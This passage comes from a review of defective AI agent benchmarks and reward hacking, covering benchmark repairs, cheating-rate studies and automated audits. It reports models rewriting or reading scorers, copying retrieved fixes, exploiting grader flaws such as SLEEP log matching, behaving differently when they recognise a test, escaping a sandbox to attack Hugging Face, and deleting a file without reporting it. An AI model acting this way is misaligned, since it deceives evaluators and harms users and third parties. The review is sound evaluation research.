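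Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, published its own corrected edition, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified. It corrected the instructions of 11 tasks and adjusted the containers of all 89. According to Z.ai, the container changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Some changes suited one scaffold in particular. For example, Z.ai added a note to five tasks that the agent couldn't view images, which would be wrong for many other agents.

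In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team released version 2.1, with repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks (31%). In 16 of them the instruction did not match the test, in 12 something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, and in eight the container or its limits caused the problem. Some tasks had more than one defect. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and scaffold on both versions. Most scores rose, by as much as 12.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, and no combination moved more than three places in the ranking.

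To compare the two rankings they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical and close to 0 when the two orders are unrelated. If *d* is the number of places each of the *n* agents moves and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result was 0.958. With 19 agents, this means the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, so an agent typically moved one or two places.

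This is good evidence for repairing benchmarks while people use them. Almost a third of the tasks in version 2.0 were defective, yet anyone choosing between two agents that were far apart would nearly always have made the same choice with version 2.0 as with version 2.1. The defects mostly caused good work from every agent to fail, so they lowered scores without changing the ranking much. Five tasks account for 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. On one of them, polyglot-c-py, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80% once the test accepted correct solutions it had previously rejected.

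The protection was weaker for agents with similar scores. The two weakest agents did slightly worse on version 2.1. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and these agents could seldom solve hard tasks even when the tasks worked properly. A few repairs also removed false passes. In overfull-hbox, a fault in the container had left the grader with nothing to compare the answer with, so it passed wrong outputs. The repair lowered the task's pass rate from 53% to 37%.

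Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that many of the fixes in version 2.1 began with users, and that Z.ai's work contributed to 11. Buchanan and colleagues had also built an audit pipeline in which one language model gathers the evidence on a task, another looks for defects, and a third challenges the finding and reruns the reference solution. Maintainers make the final decision. This audit newly identified 14 of the 28 defective tasks, and those 14 would still have been defective in May if the team had waited for complaints.

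The pipeline fell far short of replacing human judgement. It flagged 71% of the tasks that the team eventually repaired, and 20 of its 35 flags (57%) were for those tasks. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because its findings had helped the team decide which tasks to repair.

Buchanan and colleagues expect to need the pipeline again because software packages and websites will keep changing, and they call version 2.1 a checkpoint. The Terminal-Bench team has since made the pipeline part of its normal task review.

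### Telling agents not to cheat

Poolside had no firm measurement of how well its added sentence worked. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested such prohibitions in *Every Model Cheats*, a paper from Dreadnode, which builds AI systems for security testing. They gave 22 models 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which the agent has to break into a system and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents had a search tool, and solutions to these puzzles are on the web.

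Each model attempted each task under three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the surrounding infrastructure. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure, even with the correct flag. This produced 1,518 transcripts. The researchers left out 23 because, under the standard prompt, one model had mostly stopped immediately without attempting the tasks.

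A language model read every transcript for signs of cheating, and a program searched for commands that suggested it. A person settled the cases where the two still disagreed. The researchers counted attempts to cheat whether or not the agent passed.

| Prompt | Tasks with a cheating attempt | Passes | Passes with cheating | Tasks passed cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.0% | 210 | 78 | 26.1% |
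| Standard | 18.6% | 204 | 30 | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 185 | 11 | 34.4% |

The prohibitions worked well, considering that they take almost no effort to add. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65% of the tasks under the baseline prompt, more than any other model, and on none under the severe prompt. The share of tasks that models passed cleanly went up, probably because some agents that would have looked up the answer worked it out instead.

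Eight models still got passes by cheating under the severe prompt. The prohibitions reduced the number of tasks with web searches for solutions from 161 to 25, but the number with attempts to find the flag in the agent's own container rose from 15 to 20. In seven cases under the severe prompt, the model referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

In the first version of the paper, Kouremetis and colleagues reported that four models cheated more when told not to, a claim they have since dropped. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and even where no cheating occurred, the result of a task changed between prompts 19% of the time. They estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks out of 23 by chance alone. The largest increase was in Gemini 3 Flash, which attempted to cheat on seven tasks under the baseline prompt and 16 under the standard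 one. This increase is larger than four tasks, but with so many models in the study, one jump of that size isn't strong evidence, and it disappeared under the severe prompt.

The baseline prompt did not forbid web searches, so an agent that looked up a solution broke no stated rule. Some of the drop from 33.0% to 18.6% may come from agents that would have followed the rule earlier if they had been told about it. This is a good reason to state the rule even if some agents will ignore it. Adams and colleagues point out that evaluators can fairly penalise an agent for cheating if they have said what counts as cheating.

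### What informal repair saves and what it costs

The main argument for fixing defects as they turn up is that it takes little work and directs that work to where it is needed. Poolside's team easily found the cause of their 20-point jump once they looked. Running agents on the tasks also exposes faults that reviewers miss, because a reviewer has to imagine the correct solutions that a test might reject, while a capable agent writes one. When Dan and colleagues had strong agents attempt every task and examined the failures, they found 39 suspect tasks that a comparison of the instructions, tests and reference solutions had not flagged.

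Small repairs also preserve most of what people already know about a benchmark. Terminal-Bench 2.1 left 61 tasks unchanged, and the two versions are similar enough that old and new rankings can be compared. A new benchmark would have had no past results, and possibly worse defects. People who moved from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro went from a benchmark with at least 82 known bad problems out of 500 to one in which about 30% of the tasks were broken.

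But several repaired versions can be in use at once. Terminal-Bench's *Benchmarks* page lists versions 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 as active, while Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page marks that version as archived. Z.ai has its own edition. SWE-bench Pro exists as the original 731 tasks, the edition with 102 corrections, and V2, which has 642 tasks. If one company reports a score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and another on 2.1, a difference of 12 points could come entirely from the version. Buchanan and colleagues could separate the effect of the version from differences between agents only by running all 19 agents on both versions.

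Informal repair also does not record which tasks were never checked, so a task without a complaint may be either sound or unexamined. Z.ai's 11 corrected instructions gave no reason to trust the instructions of the other 78 tasks, and the later audit found defects in some of them. Even the record of what was fixed can be unclear. For the task query-optimize, the Terminal-Bench release note describes a conflict between two dialects of a database language, while Buchanan and colleagues describe an unstated rule against altering the database file. The task may have had both faults, but each account mentions only one.

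Companies probably report tasks their models failed unfairly more often than tasks they passed unfairly, because correcting a false fail raises their score and correcting a false pass lowers it. Poolside did report a leak that had favoured its own model, so companies don't always follow this incentive. But a benchmark that relies on its users' complaints is likely to lose its false fails sooner than its false passes, and its scores will then drift upward even if the models stay the same.

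## Do more capable models make harness failures worse?

A defect that no agent exploited last year can produce many false passes this year, because models change. A stronger agent may be better at finding defects, and it may be more or less inclined to use the ones it finds. Evaluators also need harder and longer tasks to test it, which give defects more places to occur.

A rough formula keeps these effects apart. Among the tasks an agent can't solve honestly, let *d* be the share that have an exploitable defect, *f* the chance that the agent finds the defect, and *u* the chance that it then uses it. If every exploit works, the rate of false passes from exploitation is

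$$a = d \times f \times u$$

With *d* = 0.3, *f* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.1, the rate is 1.5%. Suppose a successor model finds 90% of the defects. If it uses 2% of those it finds, the rate falls to about 0.5%, but if it uses 50%, the rate rises to 13.5%. Better models can therefore make the problem worse or milder, depending on how their developers train them. Most studies measure only the combined rate, so identifying which factor changed takes some care.

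### One model on two sets of tasks

In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described agents that rewrote scoring code or looked up the answers used to check their work. Many of the examples came from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer calculated the correct answer before it called o3's program, so the program searched the scorer's memory for that answer and returned it. The program also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the processor to finish, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

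METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a smaller set of machine-learning research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run. The model was the same, so a difference in general capability can't explain why the rate was more than 43 times higher on RE-Bench. METR suggests that RE-Bench let the agent read the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have given the agent the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and the scaffold was different.

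Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain much of this behaviour. After o3 planned the graphics-processor hack, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, METR added instructions not to cheat and ran each version of the prompt 20 times, but o3 still planned to hack the reward in most runs. The human professionals who attempted METR's tasks also stood to earn more from higher scores, but METR knows of only one case in which a person cheated as the models did, though people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. These results suggest that o3's inclination to cheat mattered at least as much as its skill.

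Models' inclination to cheat can change from one generation to the next. In the 2026 experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues, a severe warning cut cheating attempts by about three quarters. Newer models seem to respond better to a stated rule than o3 did, although the comparison is loose because the tasks were different.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 50% time horizon

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, and METR uses their average successful time as the length of the task. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to task length. If *t* is the length of a task, *h* the horizon and *β* the steepness of the curve, then

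$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures how difficult the tasks are for people, not how long the agent works. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an agent can do any two-hour job, because the suite is mainly self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. METR defined cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

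| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | None published |

METR declined to endorse any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes the model couldn't have done those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it could. Discarding them avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. GPT-5.6 Sol must have cheated in every usable run of those tasks.

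The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, but that ratio doesn't measure how much cheating improved the model's abilities. When an agent passes most of the longest tasks, its curve doesn't fall to 50% within the range of the suite. METR then has to extend the curve beyond its data, where a few changed verdicts can move the horizon by hundreds of hours. It considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives METR's results for the earlier GPT-5.4 as 5.7 hours with reward hacks counted as failures and 13 hours with them counted as successes. How reward hacks were counted mattered much less for that model, whose two results both fell within the range the suite could measure.

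Without a usable horizon, METR relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This made the evaluation less independent than a successful measurement would have been. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published summary, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

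OpenAI's own tests also point to inclination. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the company replayed real coding tasks from its employees. In about 0.25% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, a rate well above GPT-5.5's. OpenAI attributed this to the model being too eager to finish the task and reading instructions too permissively.

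### Retrieved fixes at Cursor

METR's tasks changed little between these models, but the models and their scores changed together, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was real. Jain addressed this by running models on the same coding benchmarks with and without access to the answers. Jain works for Cursor, which sells coding agents and has its own private benchmark, so it has a commercial reason to criticise public ones. But Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost more points on SWE-bench Pro than any other model in the study.

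Jain had an auditing agent read all 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-bench Pro, without telling it which had passed. In 57% of the runs, the model found the published fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's Git history. Of the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

Jain then closed both routes. A stricter harness removed the history before the agent started and blocked network access except to a list of package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point.

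These figures also show that cheating can inflate a score by much less than the cheating rate suggests. If 63% of Opus 4.8's passes used a retrieved fix, those passes made up about 55 points of its 87.1% score. Closing the routes lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without the fix. This estimate is rough because the stricter harness also blocks legitimate web use and results vary between runs.

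Jain repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages. The table shows each model at its highest reported reasoning setting, except for Composer 2.5, which has only one entry.

| Model | Open access | Strict harness | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
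| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |

With open access, Opus 4.8 scored 15 points higher than Opus 4.6. Under the strict harness, the gap was 6 points, so most of the apparent progress came from retrieving answers. Among the 18 combinations of model and setting, Composer 2.5 ranked ninth with open access and last under the strict harness.

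The leaks were the same for every model, so *d* did not change. Ability probably explains little of the rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, because reading a published fix from GitHub takes only a command or two, which Opus 4.6 could surely have run. Some cases required more insight. One agent tried to reproduce an old bug in jq, a command-line tool, but the copy installed in the container was too new to have it. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

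Persistence may matter too. Opus 4.8 lost 4 to 5 points at its three lower reasoning settings and 8 to 9 at the two highest. Jain also saw more attempts when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

The GPT models don't follow the same pattern. GPT-5.5 lost slightly less than the older GPT-5.4 in both settings where Jain reports results for the two models. Three generations of Opus models are also too few to establish a general law about capability.

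### Stronger models that cheat less

Other studies found no steady rise. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder that also held the tests and the script that ran them. The agents could read or edit both, which made cheating easy. The researchers compared seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic using the same scaffold and found no significant trend in reward hacking by release date. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as capability rose.

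Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate trend. The benchmark also stayed the same, so newer models could solve more of it without cheating. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking may have moved to harder tasks, which the study didn't include.

Nine of the 154 problems had defective tests, and the agents hard-coded answers to these far more often. One problem asked for any pair of numbers that met a condition. For the simplest input, a huge number of pairs were correct, but the test accepted only (20250126, 1). An agent could hardly pass without copying that answer from the test file. GPT-5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, hard-coded answers on 0.7% of the 145 sound problems and on four of the nine defective ones. Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 2.1% of the sound problems and on three of the defective ones.

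A defect that rejects good work can therefore push an agent into reward hacking. This applies to stronger models too, because greater ability doesn't help a model honestly pass a test that rejects correct answers. Near the top of a benchmark, most of the remaining fails may be harness errors, so the tasks with these defects could be the main ones left on which a strong agent has a reason to cheat. Repairing false fails would then also prevent some false passes.

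In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a newer comparison that covers many more developers and records how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, followed by xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

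The most capable models were not the most prone to cheat. Rates also fell between releases from the same company, from 14.1% of runs for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far below the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but at least the most extreme differences exceed them.

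OpenAI's models seem to have changed especially quickly. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in any public model on one of its scaffolds, yet GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's comparison. The two organisations used different tasks, so the size of the change is uncertain. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the UK AI Security Institute's conclusion that training methods shape cheating and that capability only partly explains it.

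The falling rate of false passes among the best models is good news about their inclination to exploit a harness, but a leaky harness can still distort rankings. A benchmark that includes both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash may give one of them many more false passes than the other.

Gray Swan's measure also covers more than reward hacking in a benchmark. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. That is a serious fault, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent would look for weaknesses in a grader. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public tests itself.

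### Harder tasks and more capable agents

Even if inclination keeps falling, evaluators still have to build harder tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's ability. The tasks weren't hard enough to show one, and METR concluded that it would need to develop more tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". By November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks. In one of these, models had to design new evaluations for AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful,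 so evaluators can't yet rely on models to supply the harder tasks.

Long tasks usually need more checks, and a pass usually requires every check to succeed. If each of *n* checks independently has a chance *q* of rejecting correct work, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With *q* = 0.5%, a task with ten checks wrongly fails good work about 5% of the time, and one with a hundred checks about 39% of the time. Real checks aren't independent, since one misunderstanding can affect several of them, and long tasks may use fewer, broader checks. But if task writers take the same care with each check, longer tasks will still tend to be defective more often.

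Some evidence beyond the arithmetic supports this. Most of the tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.1 were hard, and o3 cheated far more on RE-Bench, METR's harder suite. But neither comparison isolates difficulty, because hard tasks may receive more scrutiny and RE-Bench also exposed its scoring function. A rise in *d* is therefore plausible but less well established than the changes in inclination.

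More capable agents can also find weaknesses that a harness's designers never considered. Faisal describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A weaker agent that tried the same thing might have failed at the first barrier, and the test's designers would not have learned that the barrier was weak. For the same reason, a stronger model may still be able to exploit a grader that a weaker model helped to harden.

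### What a low cheating rate can show

Researchers often measure a model's inclination to cheat with *honeypots*, scenarios that deliberately include an opportunity to do so. Cheating is easy to count because the researchers know where the opportunity is and what using it looks like. But honeypots leave out much of the difficulty of finding a real defect, and they test only the kinds of opportunity that someone thought of.

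The number of scenarios limits the conclusion as well. Suppose a model cheats in none of 25 scenarios drawn at random from some larger collection. At 95% confidence, up to 11% of that collection could still lead it to cheat:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/25} \approx 0.11$$

Running each scenario more often would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because it comes from the scenarios that nobody ran. The defects in a real harness are also not a random sample of the defects anyone has collected.

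Rates change a great deal between collections. Gray Swan reports a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. On a different set of honeypots, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found averages of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. The range is even wider for GPT-5. Gabor and colleagues note that GPT-5 almost never cheated on the programming-contest problems in ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests require wrong answers, but hard-coded answers on four of their own nine defective problems. They suggest that a model may be more likely to hard-code an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is false.

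A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. On one honeypot, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. The same sentence reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. A model that rarely cheats in an obvious test may therefore cheat more often when the test is less obvious.

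As a check, peralice gave Fable 5.2 a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task with known flaws that nobody had planted, and raised the target score so that honest work wouldn't easily reach it. The task measures how much an agent can speed up a piece of software. Fable 5.2 tuned its program to the test data and moved work outside the function that the grader timed. The whole study took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it gives one case of a model that resisted nearly all the planted shortcuts but exploited a real defect.

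OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, stating that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A low cheating rate is a good reason to expect less cheating of the kinds the test covers. It is a much weaker reason for maintainers to leave a defect in place, because the next agent to run on the benchmark may find the defect more easily or be more willing to use it.

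## How can tasks be audited by inspection?

Maintainers can look for defects before an agent runs into them by reading each task's instruction, tests, reference solution and environment, and checking that they agree. Human reviewers have long done this, sometimes with checklists. Language models can now do it for less than a dollar per task, which makes reviewing a whole benchmark affordable, but many of their defect reports are wrong or only partly right.

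### Checklists for human reviewers

Zhu and colleagues turned their two validity conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They started from 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that had won awards at academic conferences. They also drew on defects that other researchers had documented, software testing practices, and their own experience building benchmarks. The checklist has 10 items on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on how developers report results.

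The outcome items that apply depend on the grader. If the grader searches an answer for an expected phrase, the reviewer checks whether the answer would still pass with "not" in front of the phrase, and whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. If the grader runs a program on random inputs, the reviewer checks that those inputs could expose a mistake. For example, the function ReLU returns zero for every negative number, so a test that used only negative numbers would pass a program that always returned zero.

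Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in their reporting. Eight did not acknowledge flaws in their design or implementation.

The team then ran experiments to measure how much the flaws affected scores. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. An agent could list and overwrite the archive's contents without the password, and so score 100% without completing a job. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, lax matching and an unchecked language-model judge raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues found the 31-point overestimate on KernelBench by re-examining programs that earlier researchers had reported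 as correct.

"Seven out of ten" is therefore a count of benchmarks with at least one violation, whether the flaw lets an agent pass everything, as in SWE-Lancer, or moves scores by a few points, as in WebArena. The ten benchmarks were chosen for popularity and variety, not at random.

The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known vulnerabilities in web applications. In one kind of attack, an agent sends a query that makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is right, then uses the delay to tell whether it was. To detect this attack, the grader looked for the pause command, `SLEEP`, in the database's log. But a command can appear in the log without running, so an agent could pass by putting `SLEEP` anywhere in a query. This flaw overstated performance by 32.5 percentage points.

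Another attack makes the application contact a forbidden server. One checklist item recommends using an automatic solver to show that each task works. Mock runs for this item passed every time, which looked suspicious. The agent's container shared a network with the server, so an agent could contact the server directly without attacking the application. Success rates fell by 10% once the team blocked this route.

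CVE-Bench is a favourable case for the checklist, because Zhu was also the first author of the CVE-Bench paper and knew the code. Reviewers of an unfamiliar benchmark would probably take longer and find fewer problems.

Wang, Li and colleagues wrote a second checklist, the Agent-Eval Checklist, to accompany BenchJack, with 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. Six groups cover isolation, input handling, language-model judges, scoring, evaluation logic and permissions, and together they address the eight flaw classes. The seventh group consists of trial attacks to run before release. The questions target reward hacking, so a benchmark could do well on them and still mark good work as failed. A maintainer who wants to catch both kinds of error would need both checklists.

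Checklists take a lot of work to keep using. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that the work grows in proportion to the number of benchmarks, and that auditors must go through every question again after each revision, since repairing one test can introduce a new flaw. Software can answer some of the questions. For example, a simple search will find every place where a grader calls `eval()`, a Python function that runs text as code, but it won't find a mistake in the grader's logic.

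The engineers who repaired SWE-bench Pro spent about two hours on each task they judged. At that rate, one person working full time would need more than 30 years to review the 34,285 tasks in the largest automated audit so far.

### How Auto Benchmark Audit works

That audit used Auto Benchmark Audit, a tool by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues. A user gives it the name of a benchmark and the address of its code or data, and two agents then carry out the audit.

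The *evidence collector* downloads the code, the data and, if it can find one, the paper. It then works out what counts as a task, because benchmarks store tasks differently. A Terminal-Bench task is a folder, a SWE-bench task is an entry in a data file, and a task in a question-and-answer set may be a single question and its answer. The collector writes and runs a script that produces a manifest, which is a list of all the tasks in a common format. For each task, the manifest gives the instruction, the reference answer and the locations of the tests, solution and environment. The collector also notes where to find the grading code. The common format lets the second agent follow the same procedure on every benchmark.

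The second agent, the *auditor*, examines one task per session, so its conclusions about one task can't influence the next. In the main study, the auditor was Claude Opus 4.7, which could run commands and search files. Its prompt requires it to open every listed file before making a claim, cite a file for each finding, and report nothing if the evidence is weak. Each finding includes a category (instruction, environment or evaluation), a severity, the evidence, an explanation of the harm and a proposed fix.

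Severity runs from 0 to 2. A score of 0 means the task is fair, even if it is very hard. A score of 1, a minor issue, means a competent developer could work out what is missing, perhaps from the project's history or a library's documentation, but some would choose another reasonable interpretation and fail. A score of 2, a major issue, means even an expert couldn't work out what the instruction leaves out, or the tests check for the wrong thing.

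One major finding concerns a question in MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images. The question shows an *Annunciation* by Fra Angelico, and the test-taker has to choose the kind of building it was painted for. The answer key gives "royal palace", but Fra Angelico painted it for a convent in Florence, so the grader rejects anyone who answers from knowledge of the painting's history. The auditor had to know the right answer to find this mistake. Comparing files would not have revealed it, because the answer key is consistent with itself.

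The auditor works in one of two modes. In *static mode* it reads only the task's files. In *trajectory mode* it also reads the test output and transcripts of agents attempting the task. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran both modes on eight benchmarks. Trajectory mode marked 8.5% more tasks as having a major issue. On average, static mode caught only 53% of the major issues that trajectory mode reported, and on one benchmark it caught 29%. Some faults, such as a website that has changed since the benchmark's release, show up only when the task is run.

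Trajectory mode could be biased toward blaming the task when the auditor sees an agent fail. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues tested this by looking at tasks that the agent had passed. On most of the benchmarks, trajectory mode flagged these tasks about as often as static mode did, or more often, so its extra findings don't come only from failed runs.

Static mode takes less setup because nobody has to run an agent first. An audit costs about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

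### Results on 168 benchmarks

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues audited benchmarks cited in at least two of five recent model releases, as well as benchmarks presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. For large benchmarks they audited a sample, often of 200 tasks. All the results below come from static mode.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Major issue | Minor issue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
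| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Images and text | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
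| All | 168 | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

Mathematics benchmarks have the lowest rate of issues, probably because most answers are numbers and the graders are simple. About 65% of their major issues were in the instruction. Safety benchmarks more often rely on language-model judges and scoring rubrics, and 51% of their issues were in the evaluation.

Major-issue rates differ widely between benchmarks in the same domain. In the safety group, the auditor found a major issue in 3% of the tasks it read from SAGE-Eval and in 115 of the 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench. When the auditor flags nearly every task in a benchmark, the cause is probably something the tasks share, such as the grader. The auditor may then have made the same judgement 115 times, and if it was wrong once, it was probably wrong every time. The overall rate is therefore less certain than a sample of 34,285 tasks would suggest.

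Many of the 168 benchmarks don't test agents. The two groups closest to agent evaluation, coding and agents with tool use, have a combined major-issue rate of 16.7%. That is a better starting point than 25.7% for estimating how often agent tasks are defective.

### How often the auditor is right

An auditor's *recall* is the share of real defects that it finds, and its *precision* is the share of its findings that are real defects. Nobody has a complete list of the real defects in a large benchmark, so Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had to use partial lists.

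The best evidence for the tool comes from Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers had proposed repairs without seeing the audit. In trajectory mode, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the auditor, the tool identified the same root cause as the maintainers for 14 of the 21 defects, a recall of 66.7%. Recall rises to 81.0% (17 defects) if partial matches count, in which the auditor noticed the problem but described it differently.

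Of the auditor's 24 findings, 14 matched the same repairs, a precision of 58.3%. This understates the auditor's accuracy, because the maintainers hadn't repaired everything. The auditor flagged another 11 tasks, and when the researchers checked the seven with a major finding, they confirmed most of the findings. They also had people check samples of findings from other benchmarks.

| Findings checked | Mode | Number | Correct | Correct or partly correct |
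|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2, against the maintainers' repairs | Trajectory | 24 | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, seven other tasks | Trajectory | 11 | 72.7% | 81.8% |
| Major issues, 12 well-known benchmarks | Static | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor issues, the same 12 benchmarks | Static | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major issues, SWE-bench Verified | Trajectory | 25 | 92% | 96% |

The row for 56 major issues is the most relevant to the 25.7% headline figure, because those issues also came from static mode. Reviewers fully agreed with about 41 of them, partly agreed with about ten and rejected about five. The sample is small, so the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 83%.

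If 73% of the flagged tasks really have a major issue, the 25.7% shrinks to about 19%. But the auditor also misses defects, and correcting for those raises the estimate again:

$$\text{share defective} = \frac{\text{share flagged} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}} = \frac{0.257 \times 0.73}{0.667} \approx 0.28$$

The two errors nearly cancel, so "about a quarter" may be roughly right. But the calculation is crude, because it uses a recall measured on a single benchmark in the other mode and applies a precision measured on findings to tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, static mode marked only 21 of the 500 problems as major, while OpenAI's engineers had found serious faults in 82, so recall on coding tasks could be far below two thirds.

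False alarms and missed defects partly cancel out in the estimated number of defective tasks, but both make the list of flagged tasks less accurate. In a benchmark of 500 tasks with the rates above, the auditor would flag about 129. A maintainer who deleted all of them would remove roughly 94 defective tasks and 35 sound ones, and would leave another 47 defective tasks in the benchmark.

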